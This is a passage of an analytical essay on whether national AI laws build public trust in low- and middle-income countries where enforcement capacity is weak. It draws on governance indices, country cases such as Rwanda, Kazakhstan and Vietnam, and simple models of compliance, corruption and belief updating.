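# Do AI Rules Build Public Trust Where Enforcement Is Weak?

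## What trust, credibility and state capacity mean

Rwanda approved a National AI Policy in April 2023, setting out what the state intends to do about AI. Carrying it out would cost an estimated US$76.5 million over five years, and as of 2023 the country had found US$1.2 million of that. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI Office, which the policy depends on, had still not opened three years after the approval.

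Governments in many low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold) write AI strategies and laws while the bodies that would apply them lack staff, money or independence. A common argument for such rules is that people will not take up AI unless they trust it, and will not trust it unless someone regulates it.

The claim that AI rules build public trust where enforcement is weak is a causal one. An AI rule is a law, regulation or official policy that limits how firms and public bodies may build or use AI. It builds trust if people trust more than they would have without it. Enforcement is weak when breaking the rule seldom brings a penalty. A finding that people in countries with AI laws trust AI more would not show that the laws caused the trust, because states that legislate early may also have good hospitals and honest courts, and the trust may come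 from those. A rule also cannot change the trust of people who have never heard of it.

### Trust in what?

Trust in AI is the willingness to rely on AI systems despite the chance of harm. Trust in the regulator is the belief that the body enforcing a rule is competent, honest and acts in the public interest. Trust in government is a broader and vaguer confidence in ministries, courts, police and elected leaders taken together, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. Someone might trust the government, know nothing about any AI regulator and still refuse to ask a chatbot a medical question.

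The three affect one another. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) brings together studies which found that trust in an AI system depends partly on how trustworthy people think the organisation behind it is, and that losing trust in an algorithm can reduce trust in the organisation. These findings concern organisations that build or run AI, but if they also apply to regulators, a failed AI rule could damage trust in the state that wrote it.

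Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, explain why rules might affect trust in AI. Ordinary people can seldom judge a particular system and decide whether to accept the risk of using it, though most theories of trust in AI assume a user who does. They often do not know that they are dealing with AI, and when they know, they can rarely refuse; in the paper's words, they "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They can instead trust or distrust the wider arrangement of rules, and of resources for enforcing them, under which organisations develop these systems, which Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution". People form a view of this institution by watching whether its representatives visibly act on the rules, and the rules lose their legitimacy when rule-breakers go unpunished.

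On this account, a rule without enforcement should do little for trust and may reduce it. But the argument is theoretical, and it draws on sociologists who described how people in late modern societies come to trust bureaucracies and legal systems. It also leaves open what happens when no one detects violations. The public then sees neither the violations nor the lack of punishment, and trust might last for years until a scandal.

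### Reliance and legitimacy

Reliance describes what people do, and it does not require trust. A farmer who borrows through a phone app that scores applicants with AI relies on the scoring, but he may not trust it. Perhaps he uses the app because no nearby bank will lend to him. Philosophers have long treated trust as "reliance plus an extra factor", a formula Ferrario cites, but they have not agreed on the factor. One candidate is an expectation that the other side owes you something, so that you feel betrayed and not just unlucky when it fails you. Whatever the factor is, adoption figures do not measure trust, especially where people have few alternatives.

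*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham in defining legitimacy as the widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. An institution can easily have legitimacy without trust, or trust without legitimacy. A citizen may accept that parliament had every right to create an AI regulator and also think the regulator incompetent. Abiri gives an example of the reverse. Social media platforms gave people far more access and reach than older media did, but publics still questioned why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online speech.

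Abiri argues that law "cannot manufacture trust or substitute for safety", but can make power recognisable as rightful if the rules come from a body people already treat as authoritative, give reasons in terms they find credible, and let them challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. A poor state can meet the first two conditions with a competent legislature and good drafting. The third requires reviewers and people to carry out remedies, so weak enforcement limits legitimacy as well as trust.

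### When more trust is a bad result

Warranted trust is trust that matches how well the regulator or system performs. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a stricter, causal definition, in which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change the trust. The same test applies to regulators. If a government quietly dismissed every inspector in its AI office and public trust in the office did not change, that trust had never depended on the inspectors.

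*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust because people can arrive at the right level of trust by luck. When a new regulator has no record, luck is almost the only way to get there. The review also discusses contractual trust, the belief that an AI system will uphold an explicit contract about what it is expected to do, and notes that this belief may be unrelated to the system's actual trustworthiness. An AI law resembles such a contract because it publicly states what people may expect, and they can believe it without knowing anything about performance.

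A rise in trust after a new AI law is therefore not good in itself, and it is harmful when the law has no working regulator behind it. People who think that someone checks the AI in a clinic or a loan office may hand over more data, ask for fewer second opinions and accept refusals they would otherwise have contested. Firms gain public confidence without paying for compliance. Voters who think the problem is solved stop asking for inspectors. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, argue that an unenforceable framework misleads citizens about how well they are protected and investors about how stable the regulatory environment is. They add that the people most exposed to ungoverned AI, including rural women and informal workers, are the least likely to invoke the framework's protections.

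Too little trust is an error, as is too much. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* treats both as a mismatch between how people act and how trustworthy the system is. A patient who refuses an accurate screening tool, for example, loses a real benefit. But Knowles and Richards argue that the public has good reason not to trust AI without regulatory structures that provide real accountability. By that standard, a sceptical public in a country with no working regulator has judged its situation correctly.

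A little unearned trust might help a new regulator become trustworthy, because regulators often learn of violations through complaints, and people complain only if they expect an answer. This is plausible for a regulator that is already operating and short of cases, but it does not help one that has yet to open.

### Capacity and credibility

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, using staff, money, information and courts. Enforcement capacity is the part of state capacity used to detect violations and enforce penalties. Detecting violations of an AI rule requires people who can audit a model and have a legal right to see it. Enforcing the penalty requires money for litigation and a court willing to uphold a fine against a ministry or a large foreign company.

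A state's capacity varies by task. In Rwanda, internet penetration rose from 26 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2024, backed by real investment, while the AI office existed only on paper. Scholars have begun to divide the AI governance gap between countries into parts as well. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) lists infrastructure and access, technical talent, participation in global forums, and the capacity to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. The last is the closest to enforcement capacity, and a country could improve on the other three for years with little effect on its ability to enforce rules. The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule or policy requires and what officials and firms carry out.

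Credibility is how likely people think it is that the authorities will apply a rule as written. This belief can be mistaken. A state may be able to enforce a law but lack credibility because it uses the law for other purposes. Bangladesh's previous government used its Digital Security Act to arrest journalists and silence opponents (Wasif, 2026, *Bangladesh’s AI Moment*), so it could evidently enforce a digital law when it wanted to. Citizens will remember this when they read the national AI policy, which was still in preparation in July 2026 (BSS, 2026, *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy*).

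Credibility also depends on who is judging. Citizens want to know whether anyone will answer a complaint, and they guess from the news and from past dealings with the police, the clinic or the land office. Regulated firms want to know whether inspectors will come and whether competitors will be treated the same way, and their lawyers usually know how many inspectors there are. Investors care most about whether the rules will be the same in five years. A regulator that settles cases quietly may be credible to firms but unknown to everyone else. A worse problem may arise after a well-publicised launch, if citizens trust a regulator that firms know lacks the capacity to enforce its rules, because public trust then rises without any improvement in compliance.

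### How the indices work

The most direct measure of enforcement capacity is a regulator's enforcement record, the publicly known history of its inspections, decisions, fines imposed and collected, and court results. AI regulators in low- and middle-income countries have hardly any record of this kind. Scoring the policies themselves is a poor substitute. The criteria in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) include whether a policy establishes suitably empowered institutions and provides mechanisms for monitoring compliance, and a well-drafted policy could meet these criteria before the government hires anyone. The AGILE Index, which tracks AI governance capacity, covers 40 countries and leaves out most of the developing world. Researchers mostly use general indices of how well a state works instead.

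The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are the broadest of these, with annual scores for over 200 economies going back to 1996. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the Bank revised in December 2025. The indicators cover six dimensions. Voice and Accountability and Political Stability both concern how governments gain and lose power. Government Effectiveness and Regulatory Quality concern how well they make and carry out policy, while Control of Corruption and Rule of Law concern respect for institutions. All six measure perceptions, using only existing data from 35 sources (14 surveys of households or firms and 21 expert assessments).

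The calculation has two steps. Analysts first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The World Bank first rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, so a 2 on a four-point scale becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. It then averages each source's questions within a dimension, so that a source with many questions gets no extra weight. A statistical model treats each source as a noisy signal of the same underlying quality and estimates what the signals have in common. Since the revision, the Bank has also reported results on a 0–100 scale anchored to fixed benchmark countries.

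Three of the indicators are hard to use in studying trust. Government Effectiveness, the closest match to state capacity, includes the credibility of a government's decisions, so it cannot be used to test whether capacity produces credibility. Regulatory Quality is narrower than its name suggests. It measures perceptions of how well a government designs and implements rules that promote private sector development, so a regulator that protected citizens by fining firms heavily might not raise the score. Voice and Accountability includes questions about institutional and political trust, which makes any correlation between that score and trust in government partly circular. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that the indicators are not detailed enough to attribute a change to a specific policy. They defend using perceptions, arguing that people act on what they expect from the police or the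 courts, regardless of the law, and that corruption often leaves no written record.

Corruption perceptions are beliefs about how far officials use their power for private gain, as distinct from measured corruption. The best-known index of them comes from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation with chapters in over 100 countries. The current edition, Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). It combines 13 sources from 12 institutions, and a country needs at least three of them to appear. The method note from Transparency International gives the conversion for each source:

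score = 45 + 20 × (country's rating − source's baseline mean) / source's baseline standard deviation

A country one standard deviation better than the mean in the baseline year thus gets 65 from that source. Its index score is the unweighted average across its sources, rounded to a whole number and published with a margin of uncertainty. Because the baseline is fixed, scores can be compared across years, but only from 2012 onwards. Small year-to-year changes usually mean little.

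For the question of public trust, the index's main weakness is that it records only the perceptions of country experts and business people. One of its sources, the World Justice Project, also polls the general public, but Transparency International uses only the experts' answers. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* states that the index does not cover citizens' own perceptions or experience of corruption, which the organisation measures in a separate survey, the Global Corruption Barometer. A woman who pays a clerk for a birth certificate meets different officials from an executive who bids for public contracts, and her own view is likely to shape her trust in a new regulator. The World Bank's Control of Corruption score combines household surveys with expert ratings. It shares many sources with Transparency International's index, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation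 than it looks.

### Kinds of evidence

AI rules in these countries are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence on whether they build trust is indirect. Formal models can show which combinations of penalties, bribes and beliefs would make a rule credible, but not whether any real country fits their assumptions. Opinion surveys can show that trust and perceptions of corruption vary together, but cannot by themselves show which causes which. Interviews can show why people distrust a regulator, but the samples are too small to estimate how common those reasons are. Experiments allow researchers to trace a difference in answers to one feature of a regulator, for example by asking people to choose between options whose features vary at random (a conjoint experiment), but the regulator is often just a short description on a screen. Data protection authorities (the public bodies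 that enforce a country's law on personal data), medicines regulators and telecom regulators have real enforcement records from countries short of staff and money, though a list of fines does not measure what the public believed. Peer evaluations, in which other states or an international body formally assess one state's enforcement, can show whether outside assessors found a national regime working, but they do not show whether its citizens noticed.

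## AI rules in low- and middle-income countries and how far they are enforced

The public can see a regulator enforce AI rules only where binding rules exist. A national strategy states a government's goals but does not bind companies, and a draft law has no force until a legislature passes it. A binding law creates duties that an inspector or a judge could enforce. However, according to the comparison of eight jurisdictions in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, even a binding provision may not take practical effect until there is further guidance and an institution with enough authority to apply it.

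Most AI rules in poorer countries are non-binding. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 135 countries looked for government frameworks on 17 topics, including children's rights, human oversight and redress. In the Global South, 78 per cent of the frameworks they found on these topics were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. The Global South here means the UN's list of developing economies, which includes rich states such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so the share for low- and middle-income countries alone may differ somewhat. The data also stop at September 2025, before Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed their AI laws.

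### Strategies and policies

Zeng, Lu and colleagues found that all 40 countries they assessed in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (2025) had published a national AI strategy. In Africa, Mauritius published the first in 2018 and over a dozen states have followed, according to technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). The table shows what Chowdhury and Das found in April 2026 about four strategies or policies and the bodies they promised.

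| Country | Document | Body promised | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | AI strategy, launched 2020, running to 2045 | AI Ethics Council | Does not exist |
| Rwanda | National AI Policy, approved April 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Not open |
| Ghana | National AI Strategy, launched October 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Does not exist |
| Bangladesh | Draft national AI policy, early 2026 | Seven regulatory bodies | Proposed only |

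Ghana's cabinet approved the strategy only in February 2026, more than two years after the launch. Indonesia has had the most time, and its case is the oddest because the state used AI in the meantime. In 2024 it was rolling out facial recognition for law enforcement without any legal framework, the same year its National Data Centre suffered a major breach. It evidently had the money and staff to deploy AI, but the council that was to advise on AI ethics was never set up.

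Bangladesh's plans are the most elaborate of the four. The draft would require impact assessments for high-risk systems, give the country its own large language model and set up an independent committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das contrast these plans with the country's per capita income of roughly US$2,800, rural internet penetration of 38 per cent and major government databases that cannot exchange data. They expect the proposed National Data Governance Authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the Information and Communication Technology Division, most of whom have no background in machine learning. By comparison, the EU's AI Office has around 140 staff.

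Nigeria has had an AI strategy since 2025 but has no AI law. *Nigeria's AI Ambitions vs. The Regulatory Void* (Abiola, 2026) describes a scam in which criminals put an AI-generated voice over a genuine video of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse. The cloned voice promised viewers up to $1,000 a month for online chatting, in order to take their personal information and savings. Fraud was presumably already illegal in Nigeria, but the national AI strategy contains nothing that victims could invoke.

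### Draft laws

Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled AI bills. Yilma and Mutung'u report that both bills follow the EU's risk-based approach, which bans AI systems that pose "unacceptable" risks and puts requirements on those with lower risks. Kenya's bill would set up an AI Commissioner and an AI Advisory Committee as regulators. Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were still considering legislation in June 2026.

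A country without an AI law may still have binding rules on some uses of AI. Adams and colleagues note that Ethiopia's 2024 proclamation on personal data protection gives people the right to contest fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. They also count Kyrgyzstan's 2025 Digital Code, which lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court, and a 2025 Peruvian decree that prohibits manipulative or deceptive uses of AI. These cases are exceptions, as only nine of the 76 binding protections that countries added between the two editions of their index were in the Global South.

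### Binding laws in Kazakhstan and Vietnam

Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence entered into force on 18 January 2026. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, call it the first such law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of former Soviet states. Owners sort their own AI systems into three risk levels by how much harm a failure would do. Operators of high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure must undergo audits and keep detailed technical documentation, and anyone who distributes AI-generated content must label it. The law also bans several kinds of system, including those that manipulate people or score them on their social behaviour. The bans on social scoring and on detecting people's emotions without consent allow exceptions under other legislation, so the state can exempt itself from both.

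Kazakhstan's AI law gives a role to an "authorized body in the field of artificial intelligence". The most likely candidate is the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* (Mammadov, 2026) cites as the source for the law's entry into force. If so, the enforcer would have to check the systems of the government it belongs to.

Kazakhstan's penalties are in a new article, 641-1, of its Code of Administrative Offences. According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, the article has two main provisions. One covers people who mislead others by not disclosing AI-generated content, and the other covers AI use that harms citizens' health or well-being or produces false or discriminatory information. On that description, the article does not fine a company for skipping its risk assessments unless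 harm follows. An individual pays 64,875 tenge for a first offence. The Kazakh website ismet.kz lists the fines for failing to label content in monthly index units, which Kazakh law uses for such sums: 15 for individuals, 20 for small businesses, 30 for medium-sized ones and 100 for large ones. The country's largest bank would therefore pay under US$1,000, less than seven times an individual's fine. A second violation within a year brings a higher fine, and in some cases the authorities can suspend or ban the system, which is the only one of these penalties that a large company would have much reason to fear.

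There appears to be no public report of anyone paying a fine under Article 641-1. In June 2026, the lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov contrasted AI with personal data, where Kazakh courts have a well-developed practice and often hold companies liable. That is mildly encouraging for the AI law, because it shows that Kazakh courts do rule against companies in digital matters. They also call the fines "not significant" for medium and large businesses, and think that attention from the media and the public may harm a bank or a telecom operator more.

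Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the first of its kind in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* (2026) describes it as largely mirroring the EU's AI Act. However, the EU lists high-risk uses in the law itself, while Vietnam leaves the list to the prime minister, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The resulting list has 46 systems. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, counts 31 in transport, seven concerning ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation.

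The Ministry of Science and Technology is the main authority. Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use and notify the ministry through an online portal of any they rate as medium or high risk. A decree in force since 1 May 2026 divides AI oversight among several authorities, according to the Digital Policy Alert tracker. The ministry also guides the national AI development programme, so it has to both promote and police the industry. Because providers rate their own systems, as they do in Kazakhstan, officials without the staff to audit models will mostly know about the risks that companies choose to report.

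Vietnam has had little time to enforce its AI law. The list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026, but operators of existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking. In November the government signed Decree 401, which sets fines of up to 200 million dong (under US$8,000) in the digital technology industry (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques*, 2026). The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026 (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Decree 401*, 2026). It is unclear whether its fines apply to breaches of the AI law.

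### How wide the gap is

By 2023, the year it approved its AI policy, Rwanda had raised 1.6 per cent of the money the policy needs. The government may have found more since, but by April 2026 it still did not have enough to open the office the policy calls for.

Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index as showing that middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to implement regulation, but this figure is hard to trace. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) gives the same number and attributes it to the index's "institutional dimension". The index has no dimension of that name. Zeng and colleagues report average scores for four broad areas, called pillars, and none shows a gap of 40 points. On governance instruments (strategies, laws, standards and oversight bodies), high-income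 countries average 58 out of 100 and middle-income countries 38, a gap of 20 points. One of the index's 17 narrower dimensions might show a wider gap, but neither article identifies it.

Even the 20 points do not measure enforcement. Most of the indicators for governance instruments record whether something exists, such as an AI body that the government has established or designated, or a general AI law, and a country can earn credit for a law that is still being passed. Middle-income countries score slightly higher, by 46 to 43, on a separate pillar called "AI Governance Effectiveness". But that pillar covers things like public attitudes to AI, the share of women among AI researchers and the number of open models released, and includes nothing on inspections or penalties.

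Adams and colleagues come closer to measuring implementation. Where a framework covered a topic, they found evidence that the government had acted on it in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. But they counted training courses and workshops as action. Seventy countries had run these under their frameworks, while 28 had independent oversight bodies and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Since a government could count as having acted by holding a seminar, the share of rules in the Global South that are enforced must be well below 45 per cent.

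Rich countries are also late in setting up AI enforcement. The EU's AI Act required all 27 member states to designate national enforcement bodies by August 2025, among other governance milestones, but Chowdhury and Das count only eight that had done so by the end of April 2026. Comparisons of binding law don't show these delays. Adams and colleagues credit the AI Act with 51 of the 76 new binding protections in their index, spread over 21 EU countries, at least 13 of which had not designated an enforcer if the count of eight is right. An unopened office in Kigali is therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than it looks. But EU members already have many working regulators, including data protection authorities that have enforced a shared law since 2018, while Ghana and Rwanda have much less to fall back on.

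### Why rules come before capacity

Some governments borrow the structure of the EU's AI Act partly because doing so saves them most of the work, which took the EU three years. Yilma and Mutung'u point out that Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws also drew directly on European instruments, rarely with much attention to local conditions. They suspect that this is one reason the data protection standards work badly. The EU wrote its rules for well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights, and copying the rules does not provide either.

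Outsiders also help write these countries' AI policies. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Nigeria's strategy drew on a Google report that recommended "cloud-first" adoption, a policy that would benefit Google's cloud business, and Google committed US$2.1 million to the strategy's development. Chowdhury and Das see a conflict of interest in Google's role. They accept that GIZ and UNESCO have real expertise, but say that borrowing a policy framework does not supply the foundations needed to support it.

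Funders have their own reasons to prefer policy documents to enforcement. A strategy can be finished within the term of a grant, but inspectors need salaries every year. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and wrote a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, says philanthropy keeps supporting curricula, meetings and literacy campaigns because such work is measurable, fundable and less contested. He adds that it has been slower to pay for oversight and redress.

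Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments fail to carry out reforms, call this general pattern isomorphic mimicry, which means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function. The idea comes from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. Their book *Building State Capability* (2017) argues that public organisations can survive in much the same way. Donors and investors cannot easily tell whether an agency in another country works, so they rely on visible signs such as a statute or an organisation chart. A government that supplies these receives money and approval. Making the agency work would cost far more and would annoy the ministries and companies it inspects, for little extra reward from abroad. The book also warns of "premature load bearing", in which a young organisation breaks down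 because it is given tasks far beyond its abilities. Seven new regulatory bodies in Bangladesh, with staff on loan from other ministries, would be at obvious risk of this.

AI indices may strengthen the incentive to create AI bodies without staffing them. A government that designates an AI body meets one of the AGILE Index's indicators even if that body has no staff. Dhar worries about the same effect when nearly every government can point to some commitment: "Recognition begins to stand in for remedy."

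Mimicry is hard to tell from delay, however, because both leave enforcement offices unstaffed in the first few years. Six years after its strategy, Indonesia looks more like a case of mimicry than Rwanda does. Chowdhury and Das cite research that found Rwanda's stance on data sovereignty to be genuinely protective, and the country has funded a large expansion of internet access. Vietnam adapted the European template to its own system of government, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted its rules to resemble the EU's.

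Dhar argues that frameworks in the Global South stay non-binding because governments lack bargaining power over foreign companies whose technology they depend on and cannot yet replace. Adams and colleagues add that many of these governments are trying to attract investment and secure access to infrastructure. These pressures could explain why a government would publish principles without making them binding. They do not explain why Kazakhstan, which also depends on foreign suppliers, passed a binding law, though the law's low fines may be part of the answer.

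### Law first or capacity first

Chowdhury and Das criticize unenforceable frameworks but do not want governments to wait, because biased credit decisions and deepfakes used in gender-based violence are already harming people. They ask for four things first: government databases that work together, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before they deploy AI, and a focus on two or three sectors.

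The framework can mislead citizens only if they have heard of it. Many will not have, and rural women and informal workers are probably the least likely to know about it. Investors and their lawyers do read the rules, but they can also find out that a regulator has no staff. The people most exposed to a false sense of safety are probably those who saw the launch on the news but did not follow what came after. Surveys would be needed to estimate how many such people there are.

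However, a law can create enforcement capacity. Yilma and Mutung'u object to copying the EU, but they say that Africa needs AI legislation and that legislation can create new regulatory bodies. A finance ministry will rarely give a regular budget to a regulator that does not legally exist, and an inspector without statutory powers cannot make a company open its records. Chowdhury and Das themselves call for a regulator "with real authority", which is hard to establish without a law. The empty offices in Indonesia, Rwanda and Ghana are not counterexamples, because they were promised in strategies and policies, and no statute required anyone to open them.

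Data protection is a fairer test, because many African countries did pass laws on it. Yilma and Mutung'u report that some of these countries still have no oversight body, and that others have bodies without the money to enforce anything. A law may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to create a regulator. Yilma and Mutung'u doubt that African countries should add new digital laws while the existing ones go largely unenforced. Some governments could instead have a working data protection authority oversee AI, which would avoid the wait for a new office but add to the authority's workload.

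The remaining argument for passing a law early is that people can go to court without waiting for a regulator. Kazakhstan offers some support for this. Victims of discrimination there used to rely on general legal principles, which made violations hard to prove. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that the AI law now expressly prohibits discriminatory practices in the use of AI. People who are harmed can also claim compensation under the Civil Code, but the code has no special provisions for harm an AI system causes autonomously, so they must prove an unlawful act, someone's fault and a direct causal link. When the harm results from multi-layered machine learning, the two lawyers consider it "virtually impossible" to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault.

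## Models of enforcement, corruption and trust

The AI laws in Kazakhstan and Vietnam are still new, but models can show what would follow if firms, citizens and officials behaved in certain simple ways. Putting numbers into the models helps because some conclusions depend on a single assumption, often about how much citizens can see.

### When a firm complies

A firm that ignores a safety rule saves money but risks a penalty. If it weighs only the average cost of each course, it complies when

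p × q × F ≥ c

where p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, q is the chance that the courts uphold the penalty and the state collects it, F is the fine, and c is what the firm saves by breaking the rule. The reasoning goes back to the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the size of the punishment and the spending on police and courts as choices for the public to make, since the spending affects the chance of discovering and convicting an offender. Splitting that chance into p and q is useful for poorer countries, where a regulator may find a violation and then lose in court.

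Suppose, for illustration, that the fine is $10 million and the firm saves $1 million by breaking the rule. In a country with a capable regulator, p might be 0.5 and q might be 0.9. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $4.5 million, and the firm complies. In a country with few inspectors and slow courts, p might be 0.05 and q might be 0.3. The expected penalty falls to $150,000, and the same law and fine no longer deter the firm.

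The weaker state can't easily fix this by changing one thing. A bigger fine alone would have to reach about $67 million to deter the firm. Perfect courts alone would raise the expected penalty only to $500,000. With the courts as they are, inspectors would have to catch one violation in three. Raising p to 0.2 and q to 0.5 would be just enough to deter the firm. This is a reason to doubt reforms that open an AI office but leave the courts unchanged.

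The fines in the new AI laws are far smaller than $10 million. Kazakhstan's largest bank would pay under $1,000 for failing to label AI-generated content. If labelling costs more than that, the fine would not deter the bank even if detection were certain and the court were perfect. Suspending the bank's AI system could be a stronger deterrent, because the penalty F would then include the business the bank loses while the system is off.

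Bad publicity can also partly substitute for a fine. Someone must detect the violation, but no court is needed, so the deterrent depends on p and not on q. In the weak state above, though, exposure is so unlikely that the firm would comply only if it expected to lose about $17 million in business once exposed.

The condition assumes that the firm knows p and q, or at least acts on estimates of them. It also leaves out firms that would save little by breaking the rule, such as a multinational that already builds its products to EU standards. Citizens don't appear in the condition, so the firm would behave the same way even if they knew nothing about the regulator.

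### What bribes do to the condition

The compliance condition assumes that inspectors report what they find. In *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) find that deterrence falls when inspectors take bribes to overlook violations, threaten to frame innocent people to extort money, or actually frame them.

Bribery weakens deterrence because the bribe is smaller than the penalty it replaces. A firm caught in the weaker state expects to pay 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, if the inspector reports it, so any bribe below $3 million saves the firm money. If the firm and the inspector settle on $1.5 million, the expected cost of breaking the rule halves, from $150,000 to $75,000. Polinsky and Shavell add, in an earlier version of their article, that the state may not be able to offset this by raising the fine.

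False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less valuable. If firms that follow the rules still risk a fine, deterrence depends on how much breaking the rules adds to that risk. The capable regulator detects half of all violations and wins nine cases in ten. If it also accuses 40 per cent of the firms that comply, and wins those cases equally often, then breaking the rule adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $900,000, to a firm's expected penalties. That is less than the $1 million the firm saves, so the regulator deters nobody, even though it looks formidable and collects many fines.

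The state can make bribes less attractive to inspectors by paying them for each violation they report. But Polinsky and Shavell find that such rewards encourage inspectors to frame innocent people. Where courts rarely throw out false accusations, rewards could easily make things worse.

### How a citizen might update a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person should attach to a belief after seeing new evidence. Suppose a citizen starts out thinking there is a 0.3 chance that the new AI regulator is effective. Suppose also that an effective regulator has a 0.6 chance of imposing a visible fine in its first year, and an ineffective one has a 0.2 chance. These numbers, too, are only illustrative. If the citizen sees a fine, the belief becomes

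(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56

A single fine nearly doubles the citizen's confidence. But this assumes that bad regulators are mostly idle. A corrupt regulator might fine often, to extort money or to punish the rivals of someone in government. If the chance of a fine from a bad regulator is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same news gives

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 = 0.34

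and the citizen has learned almost nothing. What counts is how much likelier the news is from a good regulator than from a bad one. A fine was three times as likely in the first calculation and only 1.2 times as likely in the second, where it would take about six fines to raise the belief as far as one fine did before.

Perceptions of corruption could affect trust by changing how people interpret enforcement. Two people with different ideas of what corrupt officials do can draw different conclusions from the same report of a fine. In Bangladesh, after the arrests under the Digital Security Act, many readers would have good reason to ask who the target was before giving the regulator credit. A fine on a company close to the ruling party would be more persuasive. If an effective regulator has a 0.1 chance of imposing such a fine and a corrupt regulator has a 0.02 chance, seeing one raises a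 reader's belief that the regulator is effective from 0.3 to 0.68.

If no fine appears in the first year, and bad regulators are the idle kind, the belief falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68 = 0.18

So a new regulator that does nothing visible should lose trust, even if nothing has gone wrong. This holds only if the citizen would have heard about a fine. If people like her hear about only one fine in ten, silence is weak evidence and her belief barely moves, to 0.29. Farmers and market traders may usually be in this position with an AI regulator in the capital.

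The same reasoning applies to the announcement of an AI law. If governments that will enforce the law and governments that will not are equally likely to pass one, the news should not change a citizen's trust in the regulator. Either kind of government can easily pass a statute or hold a launch ceremony, so these are weak evidence that it will enforce the law. A budget line for inspectors would be better evidence, though few citizens read budgets.

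This is a demanding standard for reasonable belief, because the citizen has to know roughly how often good and bad regulators each impose fines. Experiments can test whether news of enforcement changes people's beliefs in this way.

### Why people may want rules from corrupt officials

In the models so far, the rules already exist and citizens only observe. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) model a society whose members also vote on the rules and staff the offices that apply them. They wanted to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention.

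The model begins with families raising their children to be civic or uncivic. Civic people respect strangers, and uncivic people are willing to cheat them. A share α of people are civic. An adult can do routine work, which produces nothing extra, or start a business that produces y, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Civic entrepreneurs also produce a very small bonus, ε. Each uncivic entrepreneur does harm worth e to society, such as by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Since e is greater than 1, an uncivic business always does more harm than it produces.

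People then vote on whether to regulate entry into business. Officials are drawn from the population, so a share α of them is civic. A civic official can't tell civic applicants from uncivic ones and, fearing the harm, refuses everybody. An uncivic official sells permission. Civic applicants won't pay, and uncivic applicants pay only if their business would earn more than the bribe. A bribe of b therefore attracts a share 1 − b of the uncivic applicants, and the official maximizes income, which is proportional to b × (1 − b), by charging 1/2.

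Without regulation everyone starts a business. Average output, after subtracting the harm, is

A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant who can afford the bribe meets an uncivic official. The result is

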